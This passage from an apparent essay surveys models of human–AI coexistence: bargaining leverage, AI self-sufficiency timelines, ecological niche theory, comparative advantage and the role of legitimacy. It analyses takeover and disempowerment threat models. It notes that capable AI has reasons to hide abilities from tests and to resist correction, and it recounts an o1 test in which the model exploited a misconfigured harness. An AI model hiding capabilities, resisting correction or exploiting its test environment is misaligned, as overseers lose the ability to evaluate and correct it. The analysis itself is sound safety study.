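All of these workers were bargaining with companies. Their leverage could protect humanity from an AI only if they used it for that purpose, and people who earn large bonuses from the AI boom have a good reason not to interrupt it. Their leverage may not help everyone else either. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5 percent of the population controls what the AI depends on. This elite stays as well off as before until the AI's independence passes 0.92, even if the AI doesn't care about anyone. When independence is only 0.5, the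 rest of the population needs the AI's care to be at least 0.81 to stay as well off as before. The gap comes from Mohseni's assumptions that the rest have less bargaining power and more to lose from a conflict. If the rest had the elite's values for both, they would need no care at an independence of 0.5.

### When only care is left

If the AI is fully independent and people can't hurt it, they stay as well off as before only if it cares about them. Suppose it also has all the bargaining power. The care it needs is then

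required care = capability ÷ (capability + *v*)

Here *v* is the rate at which extra resources would add to human welfare when people have the share that keeps them as well off as before. It is about 1.84 in the worked example. The table shows the required care if human productivity stays at 5 and if it grows in step with capability.

| Capability | Required care, human productivity stays at 5 | Human productivity if it grows in step | Required care in that case |
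|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.84 | 5 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 50 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 0.998 | 500 | 0.84 |

In the first case, a more capable AI gives up more of its goal for every unit of resources it leaves to people, so it has to care about them almost exclusively. In the second, people need a shrinking share (a fifth, then a fiftieth, then a five-hundredth), and the required care doesn't rise. The numbers mean little because they depend on the units of human welfare and AI output, but the difference between the two cases is important.

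Mohseni calls the assumption behind the first case the premise of insatiable goals. Under this premise, the value the AI gets from extra resources grows without limit compared with the value people would get from them. Computing as many digits of pi as possible might be such a goal, but a goal that can be completed would not. In the runs where independence, bargaining power and the human cost of conflict were all high, the median required care was 0.98 if the value of the AI's goal grew with capability and 0.51 if it didn't.

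### Making a deal last while the balance shifts

People may still have leverage today and expect to lose it. An AI that is growing stronger can promise to keep to today's terms, but people have little reason to believe it, because the AI will be able to demand better terms later. In Mohseni's model, people may therefore stop the AI's development even when both sides would have gained from continuing. Suppose today's deal gives people a welfare of 0.7 and they expect 0.3 from a stronger AI. They will stop development, although an AI that could guarantee them 0.8 might have had plenty left for itself. Mohseni suggests setting up ways to bind the AI while people can still halt it, but these would have to constrain an agent that may later outthink whoever enforces them.

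People also need to know when they are losing leverage. If they stop any AI that looks too capable, every capable AI has a reason to hide its abilities, including a well-meaning one that expects to do more good if it keeps running. Tests could then fail in the cases where people rely on them, and a hidden ability wouldn't be evidence of bad intentions.

A population of caring AI systems may not stay caring. Suppose most systems leave people 20 percent of their resources, a few selfish ones leave nothing, and each kind spreads in proportion to the resources it keeps. The selfish systems take over unless penalties take more than 20 percent of their resources on average. If the monitors are AI systems from the same population, there is a tipping point. Suppose monitoring catches 90 percent of offenders when nearly all systems are caring, and each offender caught loses half its resources. Selfish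 systems then die out if they make up less than about 56 percent of the population. Above that level, they take over because too few honest monitors are left.

If a crisis took some resources from people but left each side's alternatives to a deal unchanged, a new bargain between humans and AI would restore the old split. People's share declines over time only because independence, bargaining power and the costs of conflict change.

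### Whether leverage is really separate from capability

Two equally capable AIs might have independence values of 0.3 and 0.95, and people could expect very different treatment from them. A single scale that ranks AI systems by capability would miss this difference. The model still uses some common scales, since it treats all resources as one quantity and human welfare as another, but it makes leverage a separate dimension.

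However, Mohseni assumes that as an AI becomes more capable, it becomes more independent and the costs people can impose on it become relatively smaller. If both changes tracked capability closely enough, anyone who knew an AI's capability could work out how much leverage people had over it, and a single number would be enough. Mohseni gives reasons for the assumption but says the model doesn't prove it.

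Two historical cases show how a partner can disappear once it is no longer needed. Nearly all complex cells get energy from mitochondria, which descend from bacteria that moved into other cells. *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism, lost its mitochondrion after it acquired a chemical pathway that made the mitochondrion unnecessary. The United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles could do their work.

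Both cases support the claim that the stronger partner's dependence protects the weaker one until that dependence ends. They are weaker evidence that capability brings independence. American farmers stopped needing horses because they got better machines, without becoming much more intelligent. Likewise, a highly intelligent AI without robots could depend on humans for a long time, while a less intelligent one with good robots might not.

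Horses were also in a worse position than people would be. They couldn't organise, own land or threaten anyone, and farmers decided how many of them to breed. Mohseni points out that when a weak partner survives alongside a much stronger one, the stronger one often controls its reproduction. For example, most mitochondrial genes have moved into the host cell's nucleus. People who hope for a lasting partnership with AI presumably don't want it to control human reproduction.

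### How far AI depends on people today

Independence is a precise number in the model, but it is very hard to measure in practice. One approach is to estimate how much output would be lost if people stopped working. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter by Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR, says that removing the humans from any major sector of the economy would still cut its output by 100 percent. Tractors and combine harvesters, for example, multiply what farmers produce but would produce nothing without them.

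Cotra distinguishes three stages that a sector can reach:

- Adequacy: machines can produce at least something without people.
- Parity: losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people.
- Supremacy: output would rise if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner now only gets in the computer's way.

She thinks AI research is close to adequacy and may have reached it. AI production, which includes chips, chip factories, power stations and everything else needed to run AI systems, is much further behind. So an AI company could rely very little on its human researchers while its machines still relied completely on miners, electricians and factory technicians.

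*AI data center boom hits a human bottleneck* (Killian, 2026) explains that a shortage of skilled workers could slow data-centre construction despite billions of dollars in investment. Data centres are starting to depend less on maintenance workers, though. Meta has been testing robots that swap network cables, restart servers and reseat hardware, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026). Techstrong IT reports that these robots still need human supervision and can be slower than technicians.

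AI systems also depend on people for access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) found that models could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent cloud computers, one of the steps an AI would need to take to copy itself to new hardware. This barrier depends on how strict the checks are, and it would fail if someone let the AI use their name.

Automation can also depend on people for money. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models when automation could pay for its own expansion. At first, some of the investment comes from people's savings out of wages. After a point the paper calls breakaway, income from capital and artificial labour is enough to finance further automation. Breakaway depends on saving and investment rather than a particular level of technology, so one economy could reach it before another with equally good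 AI.

### How soon AI could manage alone

In January 2026, Cotra proposed watching for a self-sufficient AI population, one that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would have to keep the power on, repair its buildings, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build the robots that do all this. Cotra thought such a population could exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten.

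Under this definition, AI's independence from people depends on deployment as well as ability. If people kept building and maintaining the power stations, an AI that could do the job might still lack the robots to take over in time. People therefore have some choice about how fast independence grows, and it may grow more slowly than capability. Cotra doubts this choice would matter for long, because companies would race to automate their production. She expects regulation and physical bottlenecks to delay automation by no more than a couple of years.

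In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debate when AI could become self-sufficient. Timothy B. Lee, a writer who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, sees less than a 10 percent chance of that within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

Much of the disagreement is about robots. Cotra believes today's humanoid robots are held back more by their brains than by their bodies, so better AI would make them useful quickly. Lee thinks their hands are far less sensitive than human hands and that they break down too often. A prototype that costs a million dollars and needs repairs after a few days is far from matching a human body, which can work for decades. He expects companies to keep automating 95 to 99 percent of a job with cheaper, specialised machines and hiring a person for the rest. Those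 people would have to be spread around the world, since fixing a problem at a mine in Chile requires someone there.

They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI systems on much of this work by then, because automating it is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could learn the rest by trial and error. She also thinks very advanced AI might skip robots and design tiny self-replicating machines based on biology.

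Even if robots were good enough, somebody would have to make a lot of them. Factories produced about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), and most of these could do little useful work. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports that shipments quadrupled in 2026 but that most of the machines were still in laboratories and showrooms. The tightest bottleneck is precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Current supplies would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year.

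Denain and Rivière imagine that robots suddenly become useful and demand surges at the end of 2027. They think factories could clearly produce 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Reaching 10 million would take about 40,000 construction workers and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run the factories, so the first large wave of robots would depend on human labour.

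Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems. If the number is 30 million and each robot replaces one person, building enough robots would take ten years at 3 million a year, or three years at 10 million. Robots can work at night, which would shorten these times, but they also wear out, which would lengthen them. Denain and Rivière also leave out robots that help to build robots. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how such robots could let the industrial base double many times without waiting for human workers. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that this will start later and go more slowly than improvements in AI software, partly because building a robot takes much longer than copying a program.

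On this evidence, capability and independence probably rise together over several decades but not from year to year. AI has improved enormously at research and programming, but the physical production it depends on still stops without people. Mohseni's assumption therefore looks reasonable as a long-run trend but describes the present poorly, and that could remain the case for a few years or for most of the century.

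Humans could lose their leverage before AI becomes self-sufficient. Lee agrees that an AI could need human physical labor long after it has stopped needing human expertise, and that it could direct workers through cameras and earpieces. Such workers would be easy to replace, so they could demand little even if there were millions of them. Cotra worries about the point when an AI needs only a few thousand people, because it could then rely on volunteers or coerced workers. She would like someone to map the whole AI supply chain and track how many people it needs.

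### If the AI needs nothing from people

An AI that can do without people might leave them alone. Mohseni accepts this for the case where humans lose nothing when talks fail. The two sides would then have no mutualism, but people would be as well off as before AI. More generally, if an AI is fully independent, uncaring and impossible to hurt, people in the model get their disagreement point, which isn't necessarily close to zero. If they lose 30 percent of their former welfare when talks fail, they keep 70 percent. The tipping argument holds only if this loss approaches 100 percent.

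The loss can come from higher prices as well as from violence. If AI companies bid the price of electricity up to ten times its old level, a household that spends $1,500 a year would need $15,000 for the same supply. The economics writer Noah Smith, whom Mohseni cites, is optimistic about human jobs except in this case. He says that if energy can be turned into computing power, it might be profitable to starve people in order to run more AI. People who own power stations would gain from the higher price, provided the AI has to buy their electricity rather than take it.

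People who value the ability to correct the AI would also object to being left alone on these terms, even if they kept their food and houses. Even an AI with modest goals has a reason to resist correction. Mohseni finds that the more likely people are to correct the AI, the more it has to care about them to let them keep that ability.

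## Separate niches: when a weaker population persists beside a stronger one

A weaker party with no leverage can still survive if it depends on different resources from the stronger one. City sparrows can't bargain with people, but they survive by using seeds, crumbs and gaps under roofs that people don't use. Ecologists have worked out an exact condition for two competing species to coexist.

### Competitive exclusion

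The theory starts from a principle that Hardin (1960) states in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle* as "Complete competitors cannot coexist". If two populations live in the same place in exactly the same way, and one multiplies even slightly faster, it eventually replaces the other. Hardin compares this to a bank with two depositors, one earning 2 percent interest and the other 2.01 percent. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, the bank takes half, in proportion to what each holds. The depositor with the higher rate ends up with all the money.

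This is the slide that the share equation describes, with a very small growth gap. If the depositors start with equal balances, the luckier one needs about 47,000 years to hold 99 percent of the money, so the principle predicts which depositor will win, but not how long it will take.

Hardin admits that nobody can test the principle by itself. When two similar species coexist, ecologists assume there is an unnoticed difference between them and keep looking for it. This resembles the explanation by lack of will, which Guzzini criticised because nothing could prove it wrong. Hardin still thinks the principle is useful, because it requires an explanation for every case of coexistence. It seems fair to ask anyone who expects humans to last beside a superintelligence for an explanation too.

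When two species need the same single resource, the one that can survive on less of it wins. Simha (2022) attributes this rule to the ecologist David Tilman and connects it to the older idea that a community can hold about as many species as there are separate resources. But Armstrong and McGehee (1976), in *Coexistence of Species Competing for Shared Resources*, point out that the usual proofs of that idea assume growth rises linearly with the supply of resources. They dropped that assumption and built a model in which any number of species can live on four resources.

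### Chesson's condition

Most real competitors overlap only partly. The ecologist Peter Chesson worked out how much overlap a weaker species can survive, and the two-species version follows from the Lotka–Volterra equations, the standard model of competition. Here *H* is the size of the human population and *A* the size of the AI population:

growth rate of *H* = *r* × (1 − *uH* − *cA*)

growth rate of *A* = *q* × (1 − *dH* − *vA*)

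The constants *r* and *q* are how fast each side grows when nothing holds it back. The other four measure how much each unit of a population slows growth:

- *u*: how much humans limit themselves
- *v*: how much AI limits itself
- *c*: how much AI limits humans
- *d*: how much humans limit AI

Two populations coexist stably if each can recover when it is rare and the other is at full strength. AI on its own stops growing at *A* = 1/*v*. A few humans in that world grow at the rate *r*(1 − *c*/*v*), which is positive only if *c* is less than *v*, so humans can recover only if AI stops growing before it is large enough to push them out. By the same reasoning, AI can recover in a world full of humans only if *d* is less than *u*.

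Song, Barabás and Saavedra (2019), in *On the Consequences of the Interdependence of Stabilizing and Equalizing Mechanisms*, show how to rewrite these two conditions in terms of niche overlap and competitive fitness, which is how well a population copes with competition overall:

niche overlap = √(*cd* ÷ *uv*)

fitness ratio (AI to human) = √(*cu* ÷ *dv*)

Multiplying the two gives *c*/*v*, and dividing the ratio by the overlap gives *u*/*d*. So humans and AI coexist only if

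niche overlap < fitness ratio < 1 ÷ niche overlap

Chesson's *Ecological Niches and Diversity Maintenance* gives the example of a two-thirds overlap, where the weaker species survives as long as its rival is less than one and a half times as fit. If AI were a hundred times as fit as humans, the overlap would have to be below 0.01 for humans to persist. With complete overlap and equal fitness, any division of the resources can last, but nothing restores it after a shock. Ecologists call this neutral coexistence, and it matches the case in the share equation where both sides grow at the same rate.

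The formula can also give an overlap above 1 if each side limits the other more than it limits itself, as might happen when both spend their effort on sabotage. Then no fitness ratio satisfies the condition, and the side that starts far enough ahead eliminates the other.

In the model Chesson uses, a species' competitive fitness is the amount it can harvest, minus what it needs to maintain itself, divided by how sensitive its growth is to shortages. A highly capable AI could therefore be less fit than a mediocre one if it needs far more resources to run.

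### A place that shrinks to nothing

Suppose each side limits itself with a strength of 1 and humans limit AI with a strength of 0.1. The table shows what happens as AI's effect on humans increases. The last column compares the human population with the level it would reach alone.

| AI's effect on humans | Niche overlap | Fitness ratio | Highest ratio humans can survive | Human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
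| 0.5 | 0.22 | 2.24 | 4.47 | 53% |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 3.00 | 3.33 | 11% |
| 0.99 | 0.31 | 3.15 | 3.18 | 1.1% |
| 1.1 | 0.33 | 3.32 | 3.02 | 0 |

The second row comes from setting both growth rates to zero, which gives *H* + 0.9*A* = 1 and 0.1*H* + *A* = 1. The solution is *H* = 0.11 and *A* = 0.99.

Ecologists would say that humans and AI coexist stably in the first three rows, including the one where humans have lost almost 99 percent of what they could have had. The condition tests only whether a population persists, not how large it will be or whether its members live well. Eleven percent could mean a billion prosperous people or many more living in misery.

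The weaker side also recovers more slowly as it gets closer to the point where it can no longer persist. If the human population can grow by at most 2 percent a year, then after a disaster that nearly wipes it out, it grows by 1 percent a year in the first row and 0.2 percent in the second. At 0.2 percent, it takes about 350 years to double, so a second disaster could easily arrive before it had recovered from the first.

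In the table, a change in one effect moves both the overlap and the fitness ratio. Song and colleagues find that this almost always happens, and that a change which reduces overlap can make coexistence harder. For example, a policy that steered AI towards a new energy source might reduce its overlap with humans but also make it much fitter. Song and colleagues warn that the two-species condition does not extend straightforwardly to larger communities. Even if each species can recover from low numbers, one may still disappear because of how its recovery affects the others. This matters if many AI systems compete with one another as well as with people.

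Ecologists can measure these quantities by growing species together. *A native annual forb locally excludes a closely related introduced species* describes such an experiment with two plants in wet and dry soil. In both soils, the native plant could spread from small numbers into established patches of the introduced one. The native plant excludes its rival locally, although both grow in the same remnants of oak savanna. A weaker species may therefore survive across a region while losing wherever it meets a stronger one. No comparable experiment exists for humans and AI, so the condition is mainly useful for working out what a proposed niche would require.

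*Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* calculates one species' effect on another by multiplying how much the first depletes each resource by how much the second gains from it, then adding the results. A resource that only one side uses adds nothing. Suppose people live on farmland and energy, AI lives on chips and energy, and all three resources are equally valuable and renew equally fast. If energy matters to each side as much as its private resource does, the overlap is 0.5. To reduce the overlap to 0.01, energy would have to matter only a tenth as much as the private resource. So for every niche, we need to know which resource both sides would still use.

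### Jobs and comparative advantage

The most familiar proposal is an economic niche. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith argues that most people could still have well-paid work even if AI becomes better than them at every task. His argument relies on comparative advantage, which depends on how much other work each worker gives up to do a job. In his example, a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value in a medical appointment or $2,000 in electrical engineering. A human doctor would produce only $200 in the same appointment. But the AI would give up $2,000 of engineering to see the patient, so it makes sense to leave the appointment to the human.

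Smith thinks more computing power would not change this, because a richer society would find more valuable uses for it. The argument depends on AI facing some limit that doesn't apply to people. *Five misunderstandings about AI's labor impacts* makes the same case by pointing out that rich countries still trade with poor countries that are worse at producing everything.

However, the human doctor can't earn more than the $200 that their appointment is worth. The pay also depends on how scarce computing is. If the value of its best alternative use fell from $2,000 to $900, a patient could pay $900 for an AI appointment worth $1,000 and come out $100 ahead. To match that deal, the human doctor could charge at most $100. If the value fell to $800, the doctor couldn't charge anything. The doctor might find other work, but comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that it would pay enough to live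 on. *Why I'm worried about job loss* notes that the principle is compatible with people having only a few leftover tasks at a fraction of today's wages. In Mohseni's model, too, adding something isn't necessarily enough to reach the bargaining threshold.

Ownership could fill the gap. Smith assumes that people own the AI and receive its profits, but he worries that AI might demand to own itself. He also worries that a few owners could become fabulously rich while everyone else got a small raise.

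Energy is the resource both sides still need, and Smith's optimism doesn't extend to a world where AI outbids people for it. Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after cars arrived, but lost their place because city land and the time people spent looking after them had become more valuable in other uses. A bidding war over energy would work like Tilman's rule, and whoever could still break even at the highest price would win. Smith points out that markets have already allocated Colorado River water to agribusiness while nearby households went short.

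Smith doubts that energy will be the only bottleneck, because the cost of a chip factory has doubled roughly every four years while energy prices have changed little. He also expects governments to step in before people starve. When he reposted the 2024 essay in 2026, he said it could be read as an argument for some legal limit on data centres. In the equations, such a limit increases *v*, AI's effect on itself. In the last row of the table, where humans disappear, raising *v* from 1 to 1.25 lets them persist at about 13 percent. Chesson describes an equivalent in nature, where a predator kills enough of the dominant species to let a weaker competitor survive.

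In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky raises a more basic objection. He imagines two countries that each need 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia is better at making both, but trade still cuts its work from 26 hours to 25, and Sylvania's from 50 to 45. The calculation assumes that Sylvania goes on existing. If Freedonia could save two hours by taking Sylvania's land, it would gain more from that than from trading. Yudkowsky's real example is the European settlement of the Americas, where, to the settlers, the inhabitants' labour was not necessarily worth more than their land.

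A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that if machines can do all human work more cheaply, it might make sense to use the resources that keep people alive to run more machines. So comparative advantage can explain who does which job, but something else has to stop the stronger side from taking the resources the weaker side lives on.

### Earth for humans and space for AI

Humans and AI could also occupy different places, as in Bales's case of a human Earth in an AI galaxy. AI systems don't need air or a mild climate, and space has far more sunlight and minerals than Earth does. This separation would reduce the overlap a lot if AI could leave Earth early. But until it had factories in space, it would compete with humans for electricity, metals and building sites on Earth.

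Even then, the two sides would share the Sun. *On Eating the Sun* notes that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, and that mass and energy are both useful for computing. People need the Sun to keep shining on Earth, while an AI might want all the Sun's light or eventually its material.

Yudkowsky's 2024 essay argues that a superintelligence that doesn't care about people will not make even a very small sacrifice for them. He imagines one that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors, a structure known as a Dyson sphere. Leaving a gap for Earth would mean giving up only about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. He notes that Bernard Arnault, with a fortune of $170 billion, won't send you $77 just because that is the same tiny fraction of his wealth.

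The Lotka–Volterra equations support part of this. Humans persist only if *c* is less than *v*, and that condition doesn't include *d*, the effect of humans on AI. Having little effect on a competitor therefore doesn't protect a population if the competitor expands automatically. In the worked example, if AI's effect on humans is 1.1, humans disappear whether their effect on AI is 0.1 or a billionth of that.

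Needing only a small share of resources may protect people from a competitor that cares about them slightly. An AI with a very weak preference for human survival might give up half a billionth of its resources but not a tenth. Yudkowsky answers that anyone who could build such a preference into an AI wouldn't need the solar system to be large, since 800 gigawatts, a small part of the sunlight that reaches Earth, would be enough to keep human bodies running. He is right about bare survival, but the less an AI has to give up to spare people, the less it has to care about them to do so. The Arnault analogy also leaves out taxes, which he pays whether or not he likes what the money is for. Whether property law or taxation could bind a superintelligence is a separate question.

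More hopeful people often point out that very unequal species commonly coexist in nature. We protect bees because they pollinate crops, swim away from jellyfish and never think about plankton. Perhaps a superintelligence would likewise cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them. Greater capability would make it easier for an AI both to destroy us and to find what it needs elsewhere, so there may be no reason to expect a worse outcome than between other unequal species.

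The species around us are the ones that survived, so counting cases of coexistence leaves out the species that lost out completely. Being ignored also gives a weaker population little protection when both sides need the same thing. People had nothing against most of the rainforest species they have wiped out, but they wanted the land. Greater capability makes it easier both to avoid a weaker population and to destroy it, but avoiding it means leaving a resource unused. An AI that could use everything would have a reason to come back for that resource once it had run out of easier ones.

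Much therefore depends on whether an AI's demand for resources has a limit. Yudkowsky gives several reasons to doubt that it would:

- A company whose AI settled in the woods with one solar panel would call it a failure and build another.
- If several superintelligences exist, it takes only one ambitious one to use up the sunlight.
- An AI content with modest results might still build a successor that isn't, since that would also achieve the modest results.

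He also cites a security test of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. The program that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured part of the testing system, used it to start a new copy of the program, and got the answer directly. This is good evidence that training on hard problems can produce persistence, but weaker evidence of unlimited demand, because the model was completing an assigned task that had an end. The first two reasons seem stronger to me, since they depend on competition between developers rather than on what any particular AI is like.

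### Work that people want only from people

Some services may lose their value if a machine provides them. Chess programs play far better than any person, but fans still follow human champions. Patients might also want a human therapist, or children a human teacher, however well a machine could do the job. According to Mohseni, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested that people's care for other people gives humans a lasting advantage over AI. *Comparative advantage of humans and AI* calls this product differentiation instead, because the customer is buying something that AI doesn't offer. Hardin had described the same strategy in business, where a firm that doubts it can beat a rival sells a slightly different product.

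This niche can overlap very little with that of AIs, since an AI can't become a human chess champion however well it plays. But it requires customers to know whether they are dealing with a person or an AI. An AI that can pass as a person online can compete for some of the same work.

The customers also need money, the resource that both sides still share. The preference for human service can multiply people's income, but it can't replace income from the rest of the economy. Suppose people spend 60 cents of every dollar on services from one another and 40 cents on food, electricity and other things that AI companies sell. If they receive $1 from outside, such as a dividend or a government payment, they spend 60 cents of it on one another, then 60 percent of that, and so on, until their total income is $2.50. If nothing comes in from outside, they gradually spend all their money on what AI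 companies sell, and their total income falls to zero.

People can compete for status, including honours and friendships, without selling anything to AI, but they still need somewhere to live.

### A model built for humans and AI

All of this borrows a theory about plants and animals. Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, offers a model designed for the purpose. It gives every person and AI system three scores, for physical viability, trust and social legitimacy, and gives each AI system a fourth for its freedom to develop. If *x* stands for the whole list of scores, then

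rate of change of *x* = *b* − *Mx* − *νx*³

Here *b* is outside support, and the *νx*³ term is a brake that gets stronger as a score grows. *M* (a matrix that Chakraborty calls *A*) combines the other influences:

*M* = self-regulation + governance + conflict − mutual benefit

Each influence has its own weight. Chakraborty proves that if *M* is positive definite (for a single score, this means *M* is a positive number), the system has exactly one equilibrium and reaches it from any starting point. This is guaranteed if the weakest combined effect of self-regulation, governance and conflict is stronger than the strongest effect of mutual benefit.

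A version with one score shows why the sign of *M* matters. With *b* at 0.1 and *ν* at 1, the score always settles at about 0.1 if *M* is 1. If *M* is −1, there is a tipping point at about −0.1, and the score settles at about 1.05 if it starts above that point or about −0.95 if it starts below.

The proof is sound when *M* is positive definite, but much of the stability comes from assumptions:

- Mutual benefit is symmetric. The model gives a person and an AI system the same strength of influence on each other, so it can't represent a pair of effects like 0.9 and 0.1.
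- Everyone moves in the direction that raises a single overall score, which combines safety, usefulness, reversibility, development and low conflict. An AI that gains by making people worse off has no place in the equations.
- The brake rules out runaway growth in AI development from the start. A separate proof that some equilibrium always exists needs a brake on every score, although the model allows some scores to have none.
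- Conflict counts as damping, so giving it more weight makes the stability condition easier to meet. This makes sense only if both sides respond to conflict by backing away from it.

An "equilibrium" in this model is just a point where nothing changes, and people could do badly there, as in the Lotka–Volterra example.

The simulations are more informative because they allow bad outcomes. Chakraborty ran a smaller model with four variables: human viability, AI development, governance and conflict. Across a grid of 1,225 starting points, 52.5 percent led to coexistence, 40.5 percent to domination by AI and 7 percent to a state with little benefit for anyone. These percentages depend on which starting points the grid covers, so they are not probabilities. The main stability theorem doesn't apply to these simulations, because its condition guarantees that a system reaches the same equilibrium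 from every starting point, and this model has three possible outcomes.

The starting level of AI development made the most difference. Low and moderate levels mostly led to coexistence, and high ones to domination. The standard simulation scored 0.991 on an index of coexistence, and removing governance reduced this to 0.320. Very strict governance prevented domination but scored only 0.352, because it held back AI's development and left more conflict. After a shock to governance, the simulation with strict governance took 85 units of time to recover, compared with less than 8 for the standard one.

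## Legitimacy and institutional position: whether accepted authority can outlast material strength

Humans and AI coexisted much better in Chakraborty's simulations with governance than without it, but the model doesn't explain why a stronger party would let anyone govern it. One possible answer is legitimacy, the widespread acceptance that an agent is entitled to decide and should be obeyed. Legitimacy often goes with an institutional position, which gives power to whoever holds an office, a legal right or a place in a procedure. A frail judge can send a heavyweight boxer to prison because police officers and guards carry out the sentence, and they would do the same for the judge's replacement. If such power can last without material strength, humans might keep their offices and legal rights even after AI had overtaken them in wealth and force.

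### How acceptance produces power

In a 1741 essay on government, the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked why a few people can rule so many so easily when the many have force on their side. He concluded that only opinion supports rulers, whether they are tyrants or free governments. A sultan might rule unarmed subjects by force, but he still had to win over the soldiers who enforced his rule.

Max Weber, one of the founders of sociology, studied why people believe that a ruler has a right to rule. They may respect tradition, feel devoted to an extraordinary person, or accept the rules under which the ruler got the job. Most modern officials have this last, legal kind of authority, which doesn't require them to be cleverer or stronger than the people who obey them. Drivers pull over for a traffic officer even if they are more intelligent than the officer. Humans could hope to keep this kind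 of authority over a more capable AI.

People can also obey a ruler they privately consider a fraud, because they expect everyone else to obey. The political scientist Barry Weingast built a model of constitutions on this idea in 1997. A ruler can rob one group of citizens and stay in power as long as another group stays loyal, so a constitution limits the ruler only if both groups treat the same acts as a reason to resist.

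Suppose a president cancels an election, and two provinces, North and South, decide separately whether to resist. Each province gets a payoff of 5 if the constitution survives and 2 if it lives under a dictator. Resisting lowers a province's payoff by 1 and works only if both provinces do it.

| | South resists | South submits |
|---|---|---|
| North resists | North 4, South 4 | North 1, South 2 |
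| North submits | North 2, South 1 | North 2, South 2 |

Each province receives 4 if both resist, 1 if it resists alone, and 2 if it submits. Neither gains by changing its choice alone when both resist or when both submit, so the outcome depends on what each expects of the other. If North thinks that South will resist with probability *p*, it expects 1 + 3*p* from resisting and 2 from submitting, so it resists when *p* is above one third.

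The constitution can therefore be stable even though neither province could enforce it alone. If each is 90 percent sure the other will resist and a rumour lowers this to 60 percent, both still resist, and seeing this restores their confidence. If confidence falls below one third, both submit. An observer might get no warning, since the provinces behave the same way at 40 percent confidence as at 90. Larger coalitions can be more fragile. If ten provinces all had to resist, each would need to be about 89 percent sure of every other one.

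*Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) adds the problem that people disagree about which acts deserve resistance. In its model, two buyers deal repeatedly with a seller who may cheat them. A buyer can punish the seller only by refusing to trade for a while, and the threat deters cheating only if both buyers refuse. Each has a private view of what counts as cheating, so they need a public institution to classify the seller's actions. That institution needs no force of its own. Medieval Iceland, for example, had no central government to enforce the law, but its Law Speaker could settle what the law was.

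A weak party could have real power in such a position if the rulings are public, clear and stable, and people can follow the reasoning, because each buyer must predict what the other will do. Each buyer must also gain enough from the system to join boycotts over wrongs done to the other. But Hadfield and Weingast note that the law has to protect only those who are essential to enforcing it. If two buyers can restrain the seller by themselves, the rules don't have to protect a third.

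### What coups reveal about force and expectations

Military coups are a good test of these ideas because armies could overpower most governments. The political scientist Naunihal Singh collected data on coup attempts from 1950 to 2000. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) reports that 238 of the 471 attempts succeeded.

Singh argues that coups are coordination games, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). Other scholars had compared coups to battles, which the stronger side wins, or to elections, which the more popular side wins. Singh spent hundreds of hours interviewing people about seven coup attempts in Ghana. Most of the officers said they had backed the side they expected to win, whatever their politics, partly to avoid a civil war.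 Plotters therefore seize the main radio station and announce that they have already won, which can persuade enough officers to back them for the coup to succeed.

The Soviet coup of 1991 shows that superior force can fail. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, recounts Singh's view that the plotters had much more power than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. But Yeltsin's side convinced the public and the army that the plotters had no support and that their soldiers were deserting. The plotters came to expect disobedience, called off their attack on the parliament, and soon lost.

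An elected leader can lose power just as quickly. President Joseph Estrada of the Philippines fell in 2001 after army commanders said they would no longer follow his orders, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?*. The Thai army took over in 2014 without using tanks.

Singh also found that senior officers succeed more often than junior ones. Albrecht and colleagues used their own dataset of 477 coup attempts from 1950 to 2017 and sorted plotters by political position instead of rank. Gamal Abdel Nasser, for example, was a colonel in both his Egyptian coups, but he was an outsider in 1952 and a member of the ruling junta in 1954. Plotters from inside the political elite succeeded 76 percent of the time, and outsiders 29 percent.

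This fits the coordination account, since an insider's claim that the army has changed sides is easier to believe. Sutton (2016), in *Seizing Power*, a review that shares its title with Singh's book, objects that senior officers may just control more force. In contrast, Capozza (2026) argues in *When Coups Win* that the plotters with the least firepower have the highest success rates. But Capozza also thinks these rates mainly reflect how much risk plotters will accept before they act, so outsiders may fail more often partly because they accept worse odds.

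Even people who have just won by force care about seeming legitimate. In the interview *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (Democracy Paradox, 2022), Singh says that coup leaders used to defend military rule openly. Once foreign governments and lenders started punishing coups, the leaders began denying that they had carried one out and promising a quick return to democracy. Even after six-hour interviews, Singh couldn't tell whether they meant it, but the change suggests that they feared how others would react.

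Singh also says that coups are rare in established democracies and well-organised dictatorships, and more common in countries that have already had a coup. The provinces in the table would behave similarly, because past obedience is evidence about what others will do next. Good security services could explain part of the pattern.

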